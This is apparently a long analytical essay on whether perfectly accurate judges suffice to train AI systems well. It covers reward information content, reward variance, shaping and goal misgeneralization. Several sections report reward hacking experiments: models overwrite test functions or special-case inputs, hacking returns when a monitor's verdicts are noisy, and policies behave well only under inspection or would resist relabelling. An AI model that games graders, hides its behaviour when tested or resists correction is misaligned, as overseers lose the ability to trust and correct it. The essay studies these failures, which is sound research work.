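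A condition for judging something can be substantial and still change the thing being judged. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a red chameleon sitting on a green carpet in a dark room. We need good light to judge its colour, but it turns green when we switch on the light. Johnston raised this problem, and Wright responded by claiming a match between colour and judgment only where the right conditions already hold. This doesn't settle what colour the chameleon is in the dark. A finished memo won't change because someone reads it, but a policy may behave differently under inspection, as the system in the longer pull-request story did. A judge can therefore be right about everything it inspects without showing us how the policy behaves when it isn't being inspected.

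A judge can pass Wright's test and still be infeasible. Google DeepMind's standard for feedback, described earlier, refers to a human who understands all the system's reasons and can reflect without limit. The standard doesn't define this person as someone who reaches the right answer, and they might conceivably still get things wrong, so it isn't trivial in the way "ideal" is. But nobody can reflect without limit, so the standard is vacuous in practice even though it isn't vacuous by definition. The two kinds of vacuity therefore need separate treatment.

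### Could the judge's verdict simply be the standard?

Another way to guarantee that the judge is always right is to side with Euthyphro and say that the judge's verdict makes the output good. If a good pull request is by definition one that reviewers accept, the forced-labour farms produce good pull requests. Reward hacking becomes impossible because there is no separate value for the score to depart from. This definition is as empty as the all-knowing judge, and more dangerous, because a developer can build such a judge and then report that nothing has gone wrong.

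The approach may be right for a few qualities. Wright considers the suggestion that something is funny if and only if it is disposed to amuse most people in most circumstances. If that is true, a developer could hire a large panel of ordinary people who would come very close to being an oracle for jokes. Wright finds this treatment implausible at first sight for moral qualities. Saying that an act tends to arouse approval doesn't seem to give anyone the kind of reason to do it that a moral judgment does.

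One of Johnston's objections to Wright, set out in the 2004 notes, suggests a way to tell the cases apart. We can explain John's belief that something is red by saying that it is red. If being red just meant that attentive observers in good light believe it is red, the explanation would be that John believes it because, in good light, he believes it. The objection assumes that we can swap equivalent statements inside an explanation, which one could dispute. Still, "the reviewer accepted the code because it works" is clearly a real explanation, so whether code works can't just consist in reviewers accepting it. The same goes for pension advice, whose quality depends on what happens to pensioners.

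### Arguing from a perfect judge

Physicists calculate how a block would slide down a slope without friction. No such slope exists, but the calculation shows the effect of gravity alone, so any difference on a real slope must come from something else. Assuming a perfect judge serves the same purpose in an argument about training by removing scoring errors.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues provide an example with numbers. Besides the verifier $R_a$, which is right by definition, they introduce the *human validator assumption*: a person who watches a sequence of events in a simulator can tell whether it is aligned. This names a judge and says what the judge sees, so it passes the "whatever it takes" test. Suppose that it holds, and that a person watches

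$$m \ge \frac{\ln(1/\nu)}{\delta}$$

randomly sampled runs of a policy and finds nothing wrong with any of them. If the policy's real failure rate were above $\delta$, the chance of that many clean runs would be at most $(1-\delta)^m \le e^{-\delta m} \le \nu$. With a failure rate of 1% and a 5% chance of being misled, 300 runs are enough. With one in a thousand for both, it takes about 6,900. (The bound limits how often a bad policy passes. How likely a policy that passed is to be good also depends on how many of the policies tested were bad.)

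This result gives the number of checks a developer needs and shows that the number doesn't grow with the complexity of the policy, neither of which follows from the judge being right by definition. It also shows where random testing fails even with a judge that never errs. If each run of the sorting program on a random list counts as one sequence, ruling out a single bad list, with the same 5% chance of being misled, takes about three runs for every list that exists. At a billion runs a second, that would take about 1,750 years, three times as long as trying each list once.

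The assumption has content, so it can be false. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues imagine a chatbot that learns to make people happy by gradually lowering their intelligence. If the simulator doesn't explicitly model intelligence, a person watching the simulated conversations would see happy people and approve. They call this the "matrix problem", after the film. They expect that developers could demonstrate a reliable human validator only in narrow applications. They also warn that the method doesn't carry over to real-world training, where producing the runs for a person to check could itself be dangerous.

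Failures under a perfect judge carry over to real judges more easily than successes do. A claim that a training method is safe with every judge above some level of accuracy also covers the perfect judge, so one failure under perfect scoring refutes it. A proof that the method is safe under perfect scoring does not show that it is safe with a judge that is merely very good. That also requires showing that small errors in the scores cause only small losses, which is not true in the stepping-stone example from Marklund and colleagues.

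## How much a learner can gain from correct scores

A policy can learn very little even from scores that are always correct. In the extreme case, informational vacuity, every output gets the same score and the policy learns nothing. Usually the scores differ somewhat, and how much the policy can learn depends on how often and by how much they differ.

### Counting bits

Suppose a judge's score depends on nothing except the output. Write $Y$ for the output the policy happens to produce and $S = f(Y)$ for its score. The information that the score carries about the output is

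$$I(S;Y) = H(S) - H(S \mid Y) = H(S).$$

$H$ is entropy, the average surprise, in bits, of learning a variable's value. $H(S \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty about the score that remains once we know the output. It is zero here because this judge always gives the same output the same score, so the information per sample equals the entropy of the score. If a judge scores partly at random, $H(S \mid Y)$ is above zero and each sample conveys less than the entropy of the score.

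For a yes-or-no judge, let the *pass rate* $p$ be the share of the policy's outputs that the judge accepts. Then

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

At a pass rate of 0.5, each verdict gives 1 bit of information. At 0.01, an acceptance gives 6.6 bits but happens about once in a hundred samples, and each rejection gives about 0.014 bits, so the average is 0.08 bits per verdict. At 0 or 1, we know the verdict in advance and learn nothing from it.

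A judge that returned one of 1,024 equally likely scores would convey 10 bits per score. But the basic training method turns each score into a single weight on a whole output, which limits how much a policy can learn even from an oracle. John Schulman works out the limit in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). Each update is the gradient for the sampled output multiplied by its *advantage*, which is its score minus a baseline. Given the training history, the gradient doesn't depend on the judge's scoring rule, so an update can carry information about that rule only through the advantage. The amount of information is therefore at most the advantage's entropy. If the policy never receives any reward, that entropy is zero and the policy learns nothing.

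By this count, training on 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each supplies at most 320,000 bits of yes-or-no feedback, or 40 kilobytes. Showing the model the right answer can supply far more. According to Dwarkesh Patel's essay *bits per sample*, the model gains $-\log_2 p$ bits from a shown answer, where $p$ is the chance that it would have produced that answer unaided. If $p$ is 1 in 100, the gain is 6.6 bits, about eighty times what yes-or-no feedback on the model's own attempt supplies.

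A few bits can produce a large improvement. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points out that one bit is enough to choose between a perfect candidate and a poor one. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to 91% accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems by adjusting only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. Training on worked examples needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well. However, the 26 bytes may mostly have brought out ability the model already had. It belonged to the Qwen2.5 family, which Schulman avoided in some experiments because its earlier training had included data that improved its mathematics.

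The essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) offers what it calls a speculative explanation. Learning to predict text supplies many bits, but most have little to do with any particular task, whereas every bit of reward is about succeeding at the task. The argument explicitly assumes a perfectly specified reward, so it applies best to an oracle. It also requires the policy to succeed some of the time already.

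### When all eight attempts fail

A common way to train on yes-or-no scores is to sample several answers to the same prompt and compare them with one another. The baseline is the group's own average, so a group with identical scores produces no update. For $G$ independent samples, this happens with probability

$$p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

With eight samples and a pass rate of 0.01, the chance that all eight fail is $0.99^8$, or about 92%.

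| Pass rate | Bits per sample | Groups of eight with identical scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.8% |
| 0.125 | 0.54 | 34% |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 92% |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 0 | 0 | 100% |

Eight failures contain only about 0.12 bits of information in total, and comparing scores within the group discards it. A trainer could instead use a fixed baseline of 0.5, which would make those eight answers less likely but wouldn't give the policy an example of a correct one.

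Suppose a policy writes a fully correct sorting program 1 time in 100, and each of its other programs fails only on some very rare list. A test suite of random lists accepts every program, so it never produces an update. A yes-or-no oracle rejects every flawed program, but 92% of groups of eight contain only flawed programs and still produce no update. On average, the developer has to sample about thirteen groups, or a little over 100 programs, to get one useful comparison.

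Silent groups are common on real problems too. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) applied the formula to 215,608 mathematics problems, using one 8-billion-parameter model's success rate over 64 attempts at each problem. With groups of eight, 44% of problems would produce no update, and with groups of 64, 17% would. Bay and Yearick call 11.2% of the problems irreducible because the model solved them every time or never. I think that figure is too high, since a model that fails 64 times might succeed at least once in the next hundred attempts.

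*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found that models did worse at checkpoints where a larger share of problems had only failed attempts, with a correlation of −0.86. This is weak evidence that such problems cause poor learning, because a weaker model fails more problems anyway.

*EP-GRPO* (2026) lists several remedies for groups in which every answer gets the same score. Some methods replace these groups with new samples, and others predict which prompts will be uninformative and skip them. Both save computing time, but the policy learns nothing from the hardest problems. Another method builds an update from the policy's uncertainty about each token. This changes the policy, but without any information from the judge about which answer was better.

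Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, change the starting point instead. When only one or two of eight attempts succeed, their method replays the opening of a successful attempt and lets the policy finish from there. When six or seven succeed, it replays the opening of a failed attempt as a handicap. In a mathematics experiment, groups that began with one success in eight averaged 3.87 successes after the head start. Training in that experiment took 211 steps to converge without replay, 186 with head starts only, and 110 with both head starts and handicaps. On software tasks, the method reached roughly the standard method's best score 2.01 times faster with a 14-billion-parameter model and 1.55 times faster with a 32-billion-parameter one. The policy learned more from the same judge because it attempted the problems from different starting points.

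### A perfect ranking that teaches slowly

Entropy doesn't depend on the size of the gap between scores. If a policy writes two pension memos with equal probability and an oracle scores them 4.00 and 4.01, the score carries one bit. But the weights in the update are −0.005 and +0.005, so the policy barely changes.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) separates two properties of a judge. *Accuracy* is the share of output pairs it ranks in the right order. *Reward variance* is the average squared distance of its scores from their mean, over the outputs the current policy produces. A judge that ranks every output correctly but leaves only tiny gaps between scores has perfect accuracy and almost no variance.

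Their main theorem gives a minimum time for training to raise the average reward by a chosen amount $\gamma$. It reads

$$t_\gamma \ge \frac{C}{L^2 J^2}\cdot\frac{1}{\bar v^{\,1/3}},$$

where $\bar v$ is the reward variance at the start of training, averaged over the training prompts. $L$ is the maximum length of an output, $J$ bounds how strongly the parameters affect the network's next-token scores, and $C$ depends on $\gamma$ and on the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times longer. The bound covers progress on any reward, including the true one, and accuracy doesn't appear in it.

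The theorem assumes a policy that picks tokens using a softmax, the standard function for turning a network's raw outputs into probabilities. It also assumes reward scores between −1 and 1, extremely small training steps, and exact gradients instead of estimates from samples. $J$ could in principle grow during training and weaken the bound, but the experiments suggest it doesn't grow enough to compensate for low variance.

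The start of the argument follows from the training formula. The gradient averages $(R - \bar R)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta$ over the policy's outputs, where $\bar R$ is the mean score, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

$$\|\nabla J(\theta)\| \le \sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(R)}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla \log \pi_\theta\|^2}.$$

If the variance is tiny, so is the gradient of the expected score $J(\theta)$, and the objective is nearly flat around the starting policy. A small starting gradient alone wouldn't rule out a slow start followed by rapid progress, but Razin and colleagues also show that the higher derivatives shrink with the variance, which stops the gradient from growing quickly.

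They then prove that a bad judge can train a policy faster than one with a perfect ranking. This result assumes a simpler policy with a separate adjustable number for every output. The perfectly accurate judge gives almost the same score to everything the policy is likely to write, and training with it can take arbitrarily long. The bad judge gives one good output a much higher score than the rest and gets the order of nearly all the others wrong. With 1,000 possible outputs, it ranks at most 0.2% of pairs correctly. Training with it is still fast if the policy already produces the good output reasonably often.

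An oracle that reports true values can't shrink the gaps between scores, but the values themselves may be close together. Suppose almost every memo the policy writes is worth between 3.9 and 4.1, and one in a million is worth 50. The oracle's scores will be nearly the same until the policy happens to write an excellent memo. A less accurate judge that overrated the early signs of a good memo could lead the policy to one sooner.

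Razin and colleagues saw something similar in their experiments. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model on prompts from UltraFeedback, a dataset of preferences between answers, with an existing reward model standing in for the ground truth. They trained five proxy reward models on its labels, varying how many of the examples came from the policy's own outputs. They also made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by shrinking the differences between the ground-truth scores, and put all the reward models on a common scale.

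| Judge | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained only on the policy's outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Proxy trained only on other outputs | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% |
| Ground truth, squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% |

Training on the squeezed judge raised the ground-truth reward significantly more slowly than training on the less accurate proxies. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on a proxy raised the ground-truth reward more than training on the ground truth did. With longer training, though, the ground-truth reward levelled off sooner under a proxy and could fall because of reward hacking.

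After one pass, the gain in ground-truth reward had a correlation of 0.83 with a judge's variance and −0.28 with its accuracy on the policy's outputs. The negative correlation shouldn't be taken as a general rule, because there were only seven judges and one was built to be accurate and slow. A measure that averaged variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

Accuracy is enough for best-of-N sampling, in which the policy generates several outputs and the judge picks the one with the highest score, without any training. Razin and colleagues prove that a judge with a perfect ranking is always optimal for this, because the size of the gaps between scores doesn't affect which output ranks first. An oracle can therefore be excellent for selecting outputs even if the policy learns almost nothing from its scores.

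### Does rescaling the scores help?

If the gaps are too small, the obvious remedy is to stretch them. GRPO, a popular training method, divides each score's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$. For yes-or-no scores with $k$ successes among $G$ samples, Bay and Yearick prove that the resulting update is exactly

$$g = \sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G},$$

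where $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the average gradients for the accepted and rejected outputs. Without the division, $\sigma^2$ takes the place of $\sigma$. A group with one success in eight then has 44% of the weight of an evenly split group, and the division raises this to 66%. When all the scores agree, $\sigma$ is zero and there is nothing to stretch. At a pass rate of 0.01, 92% of groups remain silent.

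The division also shifts effort towards very hard and very easy prompts. Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 prompts, each with its own one-parameter policy. The average solve rate on the quarter of prompts that were hardest at the start reached 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. Real language models share parameters across prompts, so the gap could be quite different for them.

Rescaling can do more when scores are graded. It turns scores of 4.00 and 4.01 into the same pair of weights as 4 and 50. In theory, this completely solves the problem of small gaps between scores. With exact gradients and no penalty for moving away from the starting model, multiplying every score by ten is the same as training ten times faster. In practice, a trainer estimates the gradient from a few samples, and Razin and colleagues warn that rescaling amplifies the noise in that estimate. In their preliminary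 tests, rescaling didn't change the overall pattern.

Rescaling scores to widen small gaps works better with an oracle than with a real judge. If the true gap between two memos is 0.01 and a human reviewer's scores are typically off by 0.1, rescaling the scores mostly magnifies the reviewer's errors. The oracle's small gaps are real, so a trainer can safely widen them. But rescaling can't supply a score for an excellent memo that the policy hasn't written yet, whichever judge is used.

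### An oracle for every step

So far the oracle has scored finished outputs. If it instead reports the long-run value of every intermediate step, the learner has hardly anything left to work out.

Reinforcement learning researchers call extra rewards for intermediate steps *shaping*. In the safe form of shaping, the designer assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

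to the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and arriving in $s'$. The discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. Over a sequence of $T$ steps, the intermediate potentials cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the potential is zero at the end, the addition shifts the total reward of every plan from the same starting point by the same amount, so the best plan stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that additions of this form never change which policy is optimal. They also proved that any other kind of addition may change it unless we know more about the environment.

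Now let the oracle supply the potential, with $\Phi$ equal to the true long-run value $V_*$, the expected total of discounted future rewards if the best actions follow. The expected shaped reward for action $a$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma V_*(s') \mid s,a\big] - V_*(s) \le 0.$$

The first term is the value of taking $a$ and acting optimally afterwards, and the second is the value of acting optimally from the start. The difference is zero if $a$ is a best action and negative otherwise. The policy can therefore act optimally by choosing the action with the highest expected shaped reward, without looking further ahead.

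Shaping also avoids the problem in Marklund and colleagues' three-state example, because it rewards changes in value and gives a policy no bonus for staying in the same state.

Suppose the pension reform requires one decision a year for forty years, with three options each time, and only one sequence of decisions succeeds. There are $3^{40}$ sequences, or about 12 quintillion, so a policy that chose at random would practically never succeed, and an oracle that scored only the finished plan would almost always give it zero. An oracle that scores each option needs to provide only 120 scores, three a year, and the policy can succeed by picking the highest each year. The policy needs no understanding of pensions, because the scores already account for what every decision will lead to. Such scores are highly informative, but an argument that assumes they are available also assumes that the planning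 has already been done.

Ng and colleagues had rougher potentials in mind, such as ones based on the distance to a goal or the number of subgoals reached. A poor potential may slow learning, but it leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so a judge used for shaping can be quite inaccurate and still useful. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the learner improved slowly even though the judge with squeezed scores ranked every output correctly.

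### The same judge with a different policy

Even the true value of every step can be uninformative. Suppose a policy writes a sorting program one token at a time, and the oracle gives the value of each unfinished program, assuming a perfect programmer completes it. That programmer could complete almost any beginning correctly, if necessary by ignoring it and writing a correct function underneath. The value therefore stays at its maximum until the policy ends a faulty program. Without discounting, the shaping bonus also stays at zero until then, so it is hardly more informative than a single score at the end.

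A more useful number would be the chance that the current policy finishes the program correctly. That chance varies greatly with how the program begins, as the head starts in Zhu and colleagues' experiments showed. It also changes as the policy improves, so an oracle would need information about both the policy and the program to report it.

Razin and colleagues prove that the best judge for training a policy can depend on the policy. They consider two good outputs and two judges. Each judge gives a high score to a different one of the two outputs and the same low score to everything else. One group of policies already produces the first output fairly often and almost never produces the second, and another group does the reverse. All the policies start with the same average true reward. Each judge leads to fast training for one group and can lead to arbitrarily slow training for the other.

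They found the same dependence in practice when they trained several language models with four publicly available reward models. The reward model that produced the largest gain in ground-truth reward differed between language models. One reward model had the highest variance for every language model, and training with it raised its scores the most. But it was inaccurate, so the ground-truth reward didn't rise to match.

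Whether a judge is informative depends on both the judge and the policy. A yes-or-no oracle for sorting programs gives no information to a policy that always fails or always succeeds, and up to 1 bit per program to one that succeeds half the time.

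## What correct scores leave undecided

An oracle could score any output in any situation, but training uses only its scores for what the policy does in the situations the developer sets up. Two policies that behave identically in those situations get identical scores, even if they would behave differently elsewhere. Suppose one policy tries to write sorting programs that work, and another tries to write whatever the judge will accept. As long as the judge is an oracle, both write the same programs. If the developer later replaces the oracle with a tired reviewer, their programs may differ.

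Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe the general problem. Let $s(f_\theta, D)$ be the score that a network with parameters $\theta$ earns on data $D$. Training can leave two candidates, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, with

$$s(f_{\theta_1}, D_{\text{train}}) \approx s(f_{\theta_2}, D_{\text{train}}) \quad\text{but}\quad s(f_{\theta_1}, D_{\text{test}}) \gg s(f_{\theta_2}, D_{\text{test}}).$$

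Which one the developer gets depends on the network's inductive biases and on chance, such as its random starting values. A perfect judge makes every score in these expressions accurate, but it doesn't determine which of the tied options training produces.

The best-known example is a video game in which the policy had to collect a coin. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) stresses that the reward was correct, because the policy received it if and only if it collected the coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the policy ignored it and ran to the end. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes that optimising a reward doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to pursue it.

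In an example from Shah and colleagues, a policy had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to follow a partner that knew the order. They then replaced the partner with one that always visited the spheres in the wrong order. The policy followed it and kept collecting penalties, even though it could observe them. Acting at random would usually have earned 0 or 1. The scores were still correct during the test, but nobody was using them to update the policy any longer.

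They found a remedy in a simpler game, where apples earn a point, collisions with monsters lose one, and shields earn nothing but protect against monsters. They trained one policy on 25-step episodes, in which monsters are almost always present. When run for 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. A policy trained on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes. The scoring rule was the same throughout and only the range of situations changed, so a developer with an oracle should use it in as many different situations as possible. That won't help with a policy that behaves well whenever it recognises a test, like the system in Shah's longer pull-request story.

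### Training on nothing but honest answers

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) increased reward hacking without training on any hacked answers or changing the type of task. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, coding problems with some test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass the wrong test only by treating its input as a special case, and they counted any program that did so as a hack.

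They used a three-step procedure called *re-contextualisation*:

1. They generated answers using a system prompt (a standing instruction from the developer) that told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution. The model hacked 28% of the time.
2. They removed the hacks. They sampled ten answers to each problem to find an honest one, filtered the results with a language-model judge, and inspected the data by hand, which turned up two or three hacks the judge had missed. This left 146 examples.
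3. They trained the model on those examples with the system prompt deleted.

On new problems of the same kind, the trained model hacked significantly more often than the original model. When the training examples still included the system prompt, hacking fell, as one would expect after training on honest answers.

They also trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's answers. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often to begin with. Every model still hacked more after re-contextualised training than after training with the prompt left in. A model can sometimes pick up a trait from data generated by a copy of itself, even if the data seem unrelated to the trait, but this can't fully explain the effect because it also appeared in other models.

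A more likely explanation is the reasoning that the model wrote before each answer. The model mentioned the test cases in half of these traces, wrote that it intended to pass the tests in 32%, and pointed out that a test was wrong in 20%. In one trace, the task was to find the smallest of three numbers. The model noted that a test expected the wrong result, considered adding a condition to satisfy it, and then wrote a correct function.

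The labels were therefore perfect only for the final answers. An oracle for output quality would have accepted all 146 programs, but one that also scored the reasoning might have rejected some. Most reasoning traces were harmless, however. Of ten that Azarbal sampled at random, seven looked innocent and one was borderline. Training a model on the programs alone would help show whether the effect disappears without the reasoning.

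A reader commenting on *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* objected that the training and test conditions differed, because the researchers removed hacks from the training data but not from the evaluation. Azarbal and colleagues say this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today. They confirmed the effect only on this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it.

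### Would reinforcement learning do the same?

This was supervised training on filtered samples, which makes everything in the examples that were kept more likely, including the reasoning. The discarded hacks have no effect. In reinforcement learning, however, an answer that scores below average becomes less likely.

Some invented numbers show why that matters. Suppose that with the system prompt, the model thinks about the tests in 60% of its answers. It hacks in 40% of those answers and in 10% of the rest, which gives the 28% hacking rate seen in the experiment. After filtering, half of the remaining answers contain thoughts about the tests.

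Now suppose that without the prompt, the model has such thoughts only 10% of the time. Training on the filtered answers pushes that share towards 50%. If the model still hacks in 40% of answers with such thoughts and 10% of answers without them, its overall hacking rate rises from 13% to 25%. A model that already thought about the tests 90% of the time would also move towards 50%, and its hacking rate would fall from 37% to 25%. This matches the direction of the results for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. (Training on honest answers should also make hacking less likely once the model has thought about the tests, so the real changes depend on which effect is stronger.)

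Reinforcement learning on the first model, with a judge that scores honest answers 1 and hacks 0, would have the opposite effect. The average score is 0.87. Answers that involve thinking about the tests average 0.6, so their average weight is −0.27, while the others average 0.9 and get +0.03. The judge scores only the final answer, but training still discourages the suspicious reasoning because it leads to more hacks. If the model always considered cheating but never cheated during training, these scores would not train it to stop considering cheating.

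A supervised stage can still affect the reinforcement learning that follows. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that hacked examples making up 5% of a 2,000-example supervised dataset were enough to make most models start hacking during later reinforcement learning. But the proxy reward in that training gave credit for hacks, so the result doesn't show that models would keep hacking under an accurate reward.

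### A perfect monitor that worked

A benchmark from late 2025 directly tested accurate judging in reinforcement learning. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems with a loophole that let the model's program overwrite the function that ran the tests. Before training, the model tried this in 0.09% of its answers. With no countermeasures, it found the loophole within about 100 training steps in every run. By the end, 79% of its answers were hacks, and another 14% were correct programs that also tried to replace the test function.

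The researchers then added a "ground-truth monitor", a judge that flagged any program that passed the model's own tests but failed the real ones. In some runs, a flagged answer lost as many points as a correct answer earned, and the final hacking rate was about zero. In others, the trainer left flagged answers out of the update, and the rate was 0.9%. Models trained either way solved more problems than a model trained without the loophole, which surprised the researchers.

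This result is compatible with the perfect-labels experiment. The monitor judged answers that the model produced under the same kind of prompt it would face later, and the penalty made hacks less likely. Azarbal and colleagues trained only on honest answers, which they had generated under a prompt that encouraged hacking. Leaving out flagged answers is closer to their filtering, and it worked slightly less well than the penalty. The monitor didn't flag correct programs that also tried to replace the test function, so those attempts kept spreading, and a few real hacks came with them. The benchmark ran the model with its reasoning mode off, so it doesn't show how the same monitor would affect suspicious reasoning.

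A judge that scores only the final result does not fully determine which method a model learns. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) similarly conjectures that if training on science problems rewards only a matching final answer, guessing and checking earns more reward than giving up, and an answer found that way earns the same reward as one the model derived.

The benchmark also shows how quickly the protection can weaken when the monitor makes mistakes. When the researchers randomly reversed 10% of the monitor's verdicts, the runs with a penalty averaged 15% hacking, because one of the three runs learned to hack. A correctly formatted answer earned 0.5 points, and passing the tests added 3. A hack therefore earned, on average,

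$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8,$$

while an honest program that failed earned 0.5. For a model that can't yet solve a problem, hacking still paid. Yet with a monitor that read the model's internal activity and was right only about 80% of the time, the penalty runs ended with no hacking. Which mistakes a monitor makes can matter more than how many. If it consistently misses one kind of hack, penalties can push a policy towards that kind, as *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) found.

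All these measurements concern a loophole that the model met in training. They don't show whether it learned a more general tendency to do what graders reward. Researchers at OpenAI tested for that tendency at several points during a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run for o3 that included no safety training. They trained two copies of the model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred a certain coding style and another authority preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The difference in how often the two copies used the style showed how far the model followed the grader. The model increasingly sided with the grader as the run went on.

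If a true-value oracle did the grading, such a tendency would do no harm and could not be detected from the scores. It would become a problem only when a less accurate judge replaced the oracle.

### When the oracle is too expensive to use every time

So far, every output has had a correct score. But suppose the oracle is a panel of experts who always judge a pension memo correctly after studying it for a year. That is too slow for scoring every output during training, so the developer has to train a reward model on the panel's verdicts and use that instead. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) says that reward models can generalise badly even from correctly labelled data, and classes this as a fundamental problem.

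One argument that this could be catastrophic assumes that almost everything else goes well for the developer. The oracle is perfect, it keeps providing labels throughout training, and the policy does aim for high scores from the reward model. But the policy can also plan, so it can predict that an action would score highly without having tried it.

The reward model is reliable only for cases similar to its training examples. It probably gives some of the enormous number of other possible cases a higher score than any good outcome, wrongly. Similarly, when researchers search for the image that a classifier rates as most dog-like, the result isn't a picture of a dog. A capable policy that could read the reward model's parameters might search the same way for a strange state of the world with an extremely high score, and then plan how to bring it about. Most strange states of the world would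 be bad for people.

The natural reply is that the oracle will label the strange output and the developer will correct the reward model. This works well for the pension memo. The policy writes an absurd memo and the reward model gives it a high score, but the panel rejects it before anyone changes a pension.

The developer can even make the scores correct on average. Let $\hat r(y)$ be the reward model's score and $R(y)$ the oracle's. Send each output to the oracle with probability $\varepsilon$, and use

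$$\tilde R(y) = \hat r(y) + \frac{A}{\varepsilon}\big(R(y) - \hat r(y)\big),$$

where $A$ is 1 if the oracle checked the output and 0 if not. The average of $\tilde R(y)$ is exactly $R(y)$, however bad the reward model is. But suppose the reward model gives a worthless memo 10 points instead of 0, and the oracle checks one output in a hundred. Then the memo scores 10 on 99% of occasions and −990 on the rest. The average is right, but the policy will produce the memo 99 times, on average, before the first correction.

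Repeated mistakes are tolerable in a draft memo, but not in output that takes effect immediately and does permanent damage. Shah and colleagues show this with a policy that learned while chopping trees, which grew back more slowly when fewer were left. The reward was correct throughout, but the policy became good at chopping before it learned to hold back, and it usually cleared the whole forest. It recovered only after a long period with almost no reward, and when an empty forest couldn't regrow, it couldn't recover at all. A policy that plans ahead may also foresee that new labels would lower the scores of its preferred plan, which gives it a reason to prevent the relabelling.

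A better reply is to have the oracle check each plan before anyone carries it out. That takes one verdict per plan, far fewer than training needs, and a perfect oracle would reject the harmful ones. This works for memos and code changes, which someone can hold back until the verdict arrives, but not for a policy that takes thousands of small actions an hour. There, the developer could penalise outcomes unlike anything in training, but the penalty would also discourage good new ideas, and the policy would have to be unable to fool the system that detects unfamiliar outcomes.

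The argument also relies on the policy aiming for the reward model's score. The policy in the coin game wasn't aiming for reward, since it ran past the coin that would have earned it. Correct labels don't determine whether training will produce a policy that aims for the score, so a developer has to allow for both possibilities.

### What a good evaluator is worth

Matthew Barnett argues in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that a usable evaluator is real progress even though it doesn't determine what an AI aims for. Barnett was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had long argued that human values are too complex to write down. In one of Yudkowsky's parables, someone wishes for their mother to be farther from the centre of a building, and a device grants the wish by throwing her out.

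Barnett points out that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could already tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an average person. People could also read and use its verdicts, which isn't true of an AI that understands human values but might lie about them or stay silent. Barnett says this doesn't make an AI care about the verdicts. Barnett considers an evaluator adequate if it's about as good as a human. Such an evaluator could rule out throwing the mother from the building but might not help with the pension memo.

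In a later exchange, Barnett argued that a reliable evaluator makes alignment simpler because developers would have to get an AI to care about only one function, which they could connect to it directly, rather than everything people value. Yudkowsky replied that nobody knows how to make an AI aim at any chosen target, so even a perfect evaluator would not determine its aims. He added that developers cannot connect an abstract function to a machine without giving it a physical form, such as a person pressing a button. An AI that investigates what controls the button will discover that drugging the person can also get it pressed. This is the tampering that Leike and colleagues distinguish from exploiting a scoring mistake.

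Barnett expects supervisors to stay in control, partly because judging an output is usually easier than producing it and partly because they can use tools that have no goals of their own. Barnett also objected that the difficulty of making an AI care about a target doesn't refute a claim about how hard the target is to specify. That seems right, but how much a good specification helps still depends on how much control developers have over what an AI learns. If they had none, and an AI's aims were in effect a random string of bits, even a simple target that took 20 bits to describe would come up about once in a million tries, and making it simpler would hardly help. With partial control, a clear target is much more useful. The ground-truth monitor is evidence of partial control, since it reduced a learned behaviour from 79% to almost nothing, though choosing an AI's aims would take far more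 control than that.

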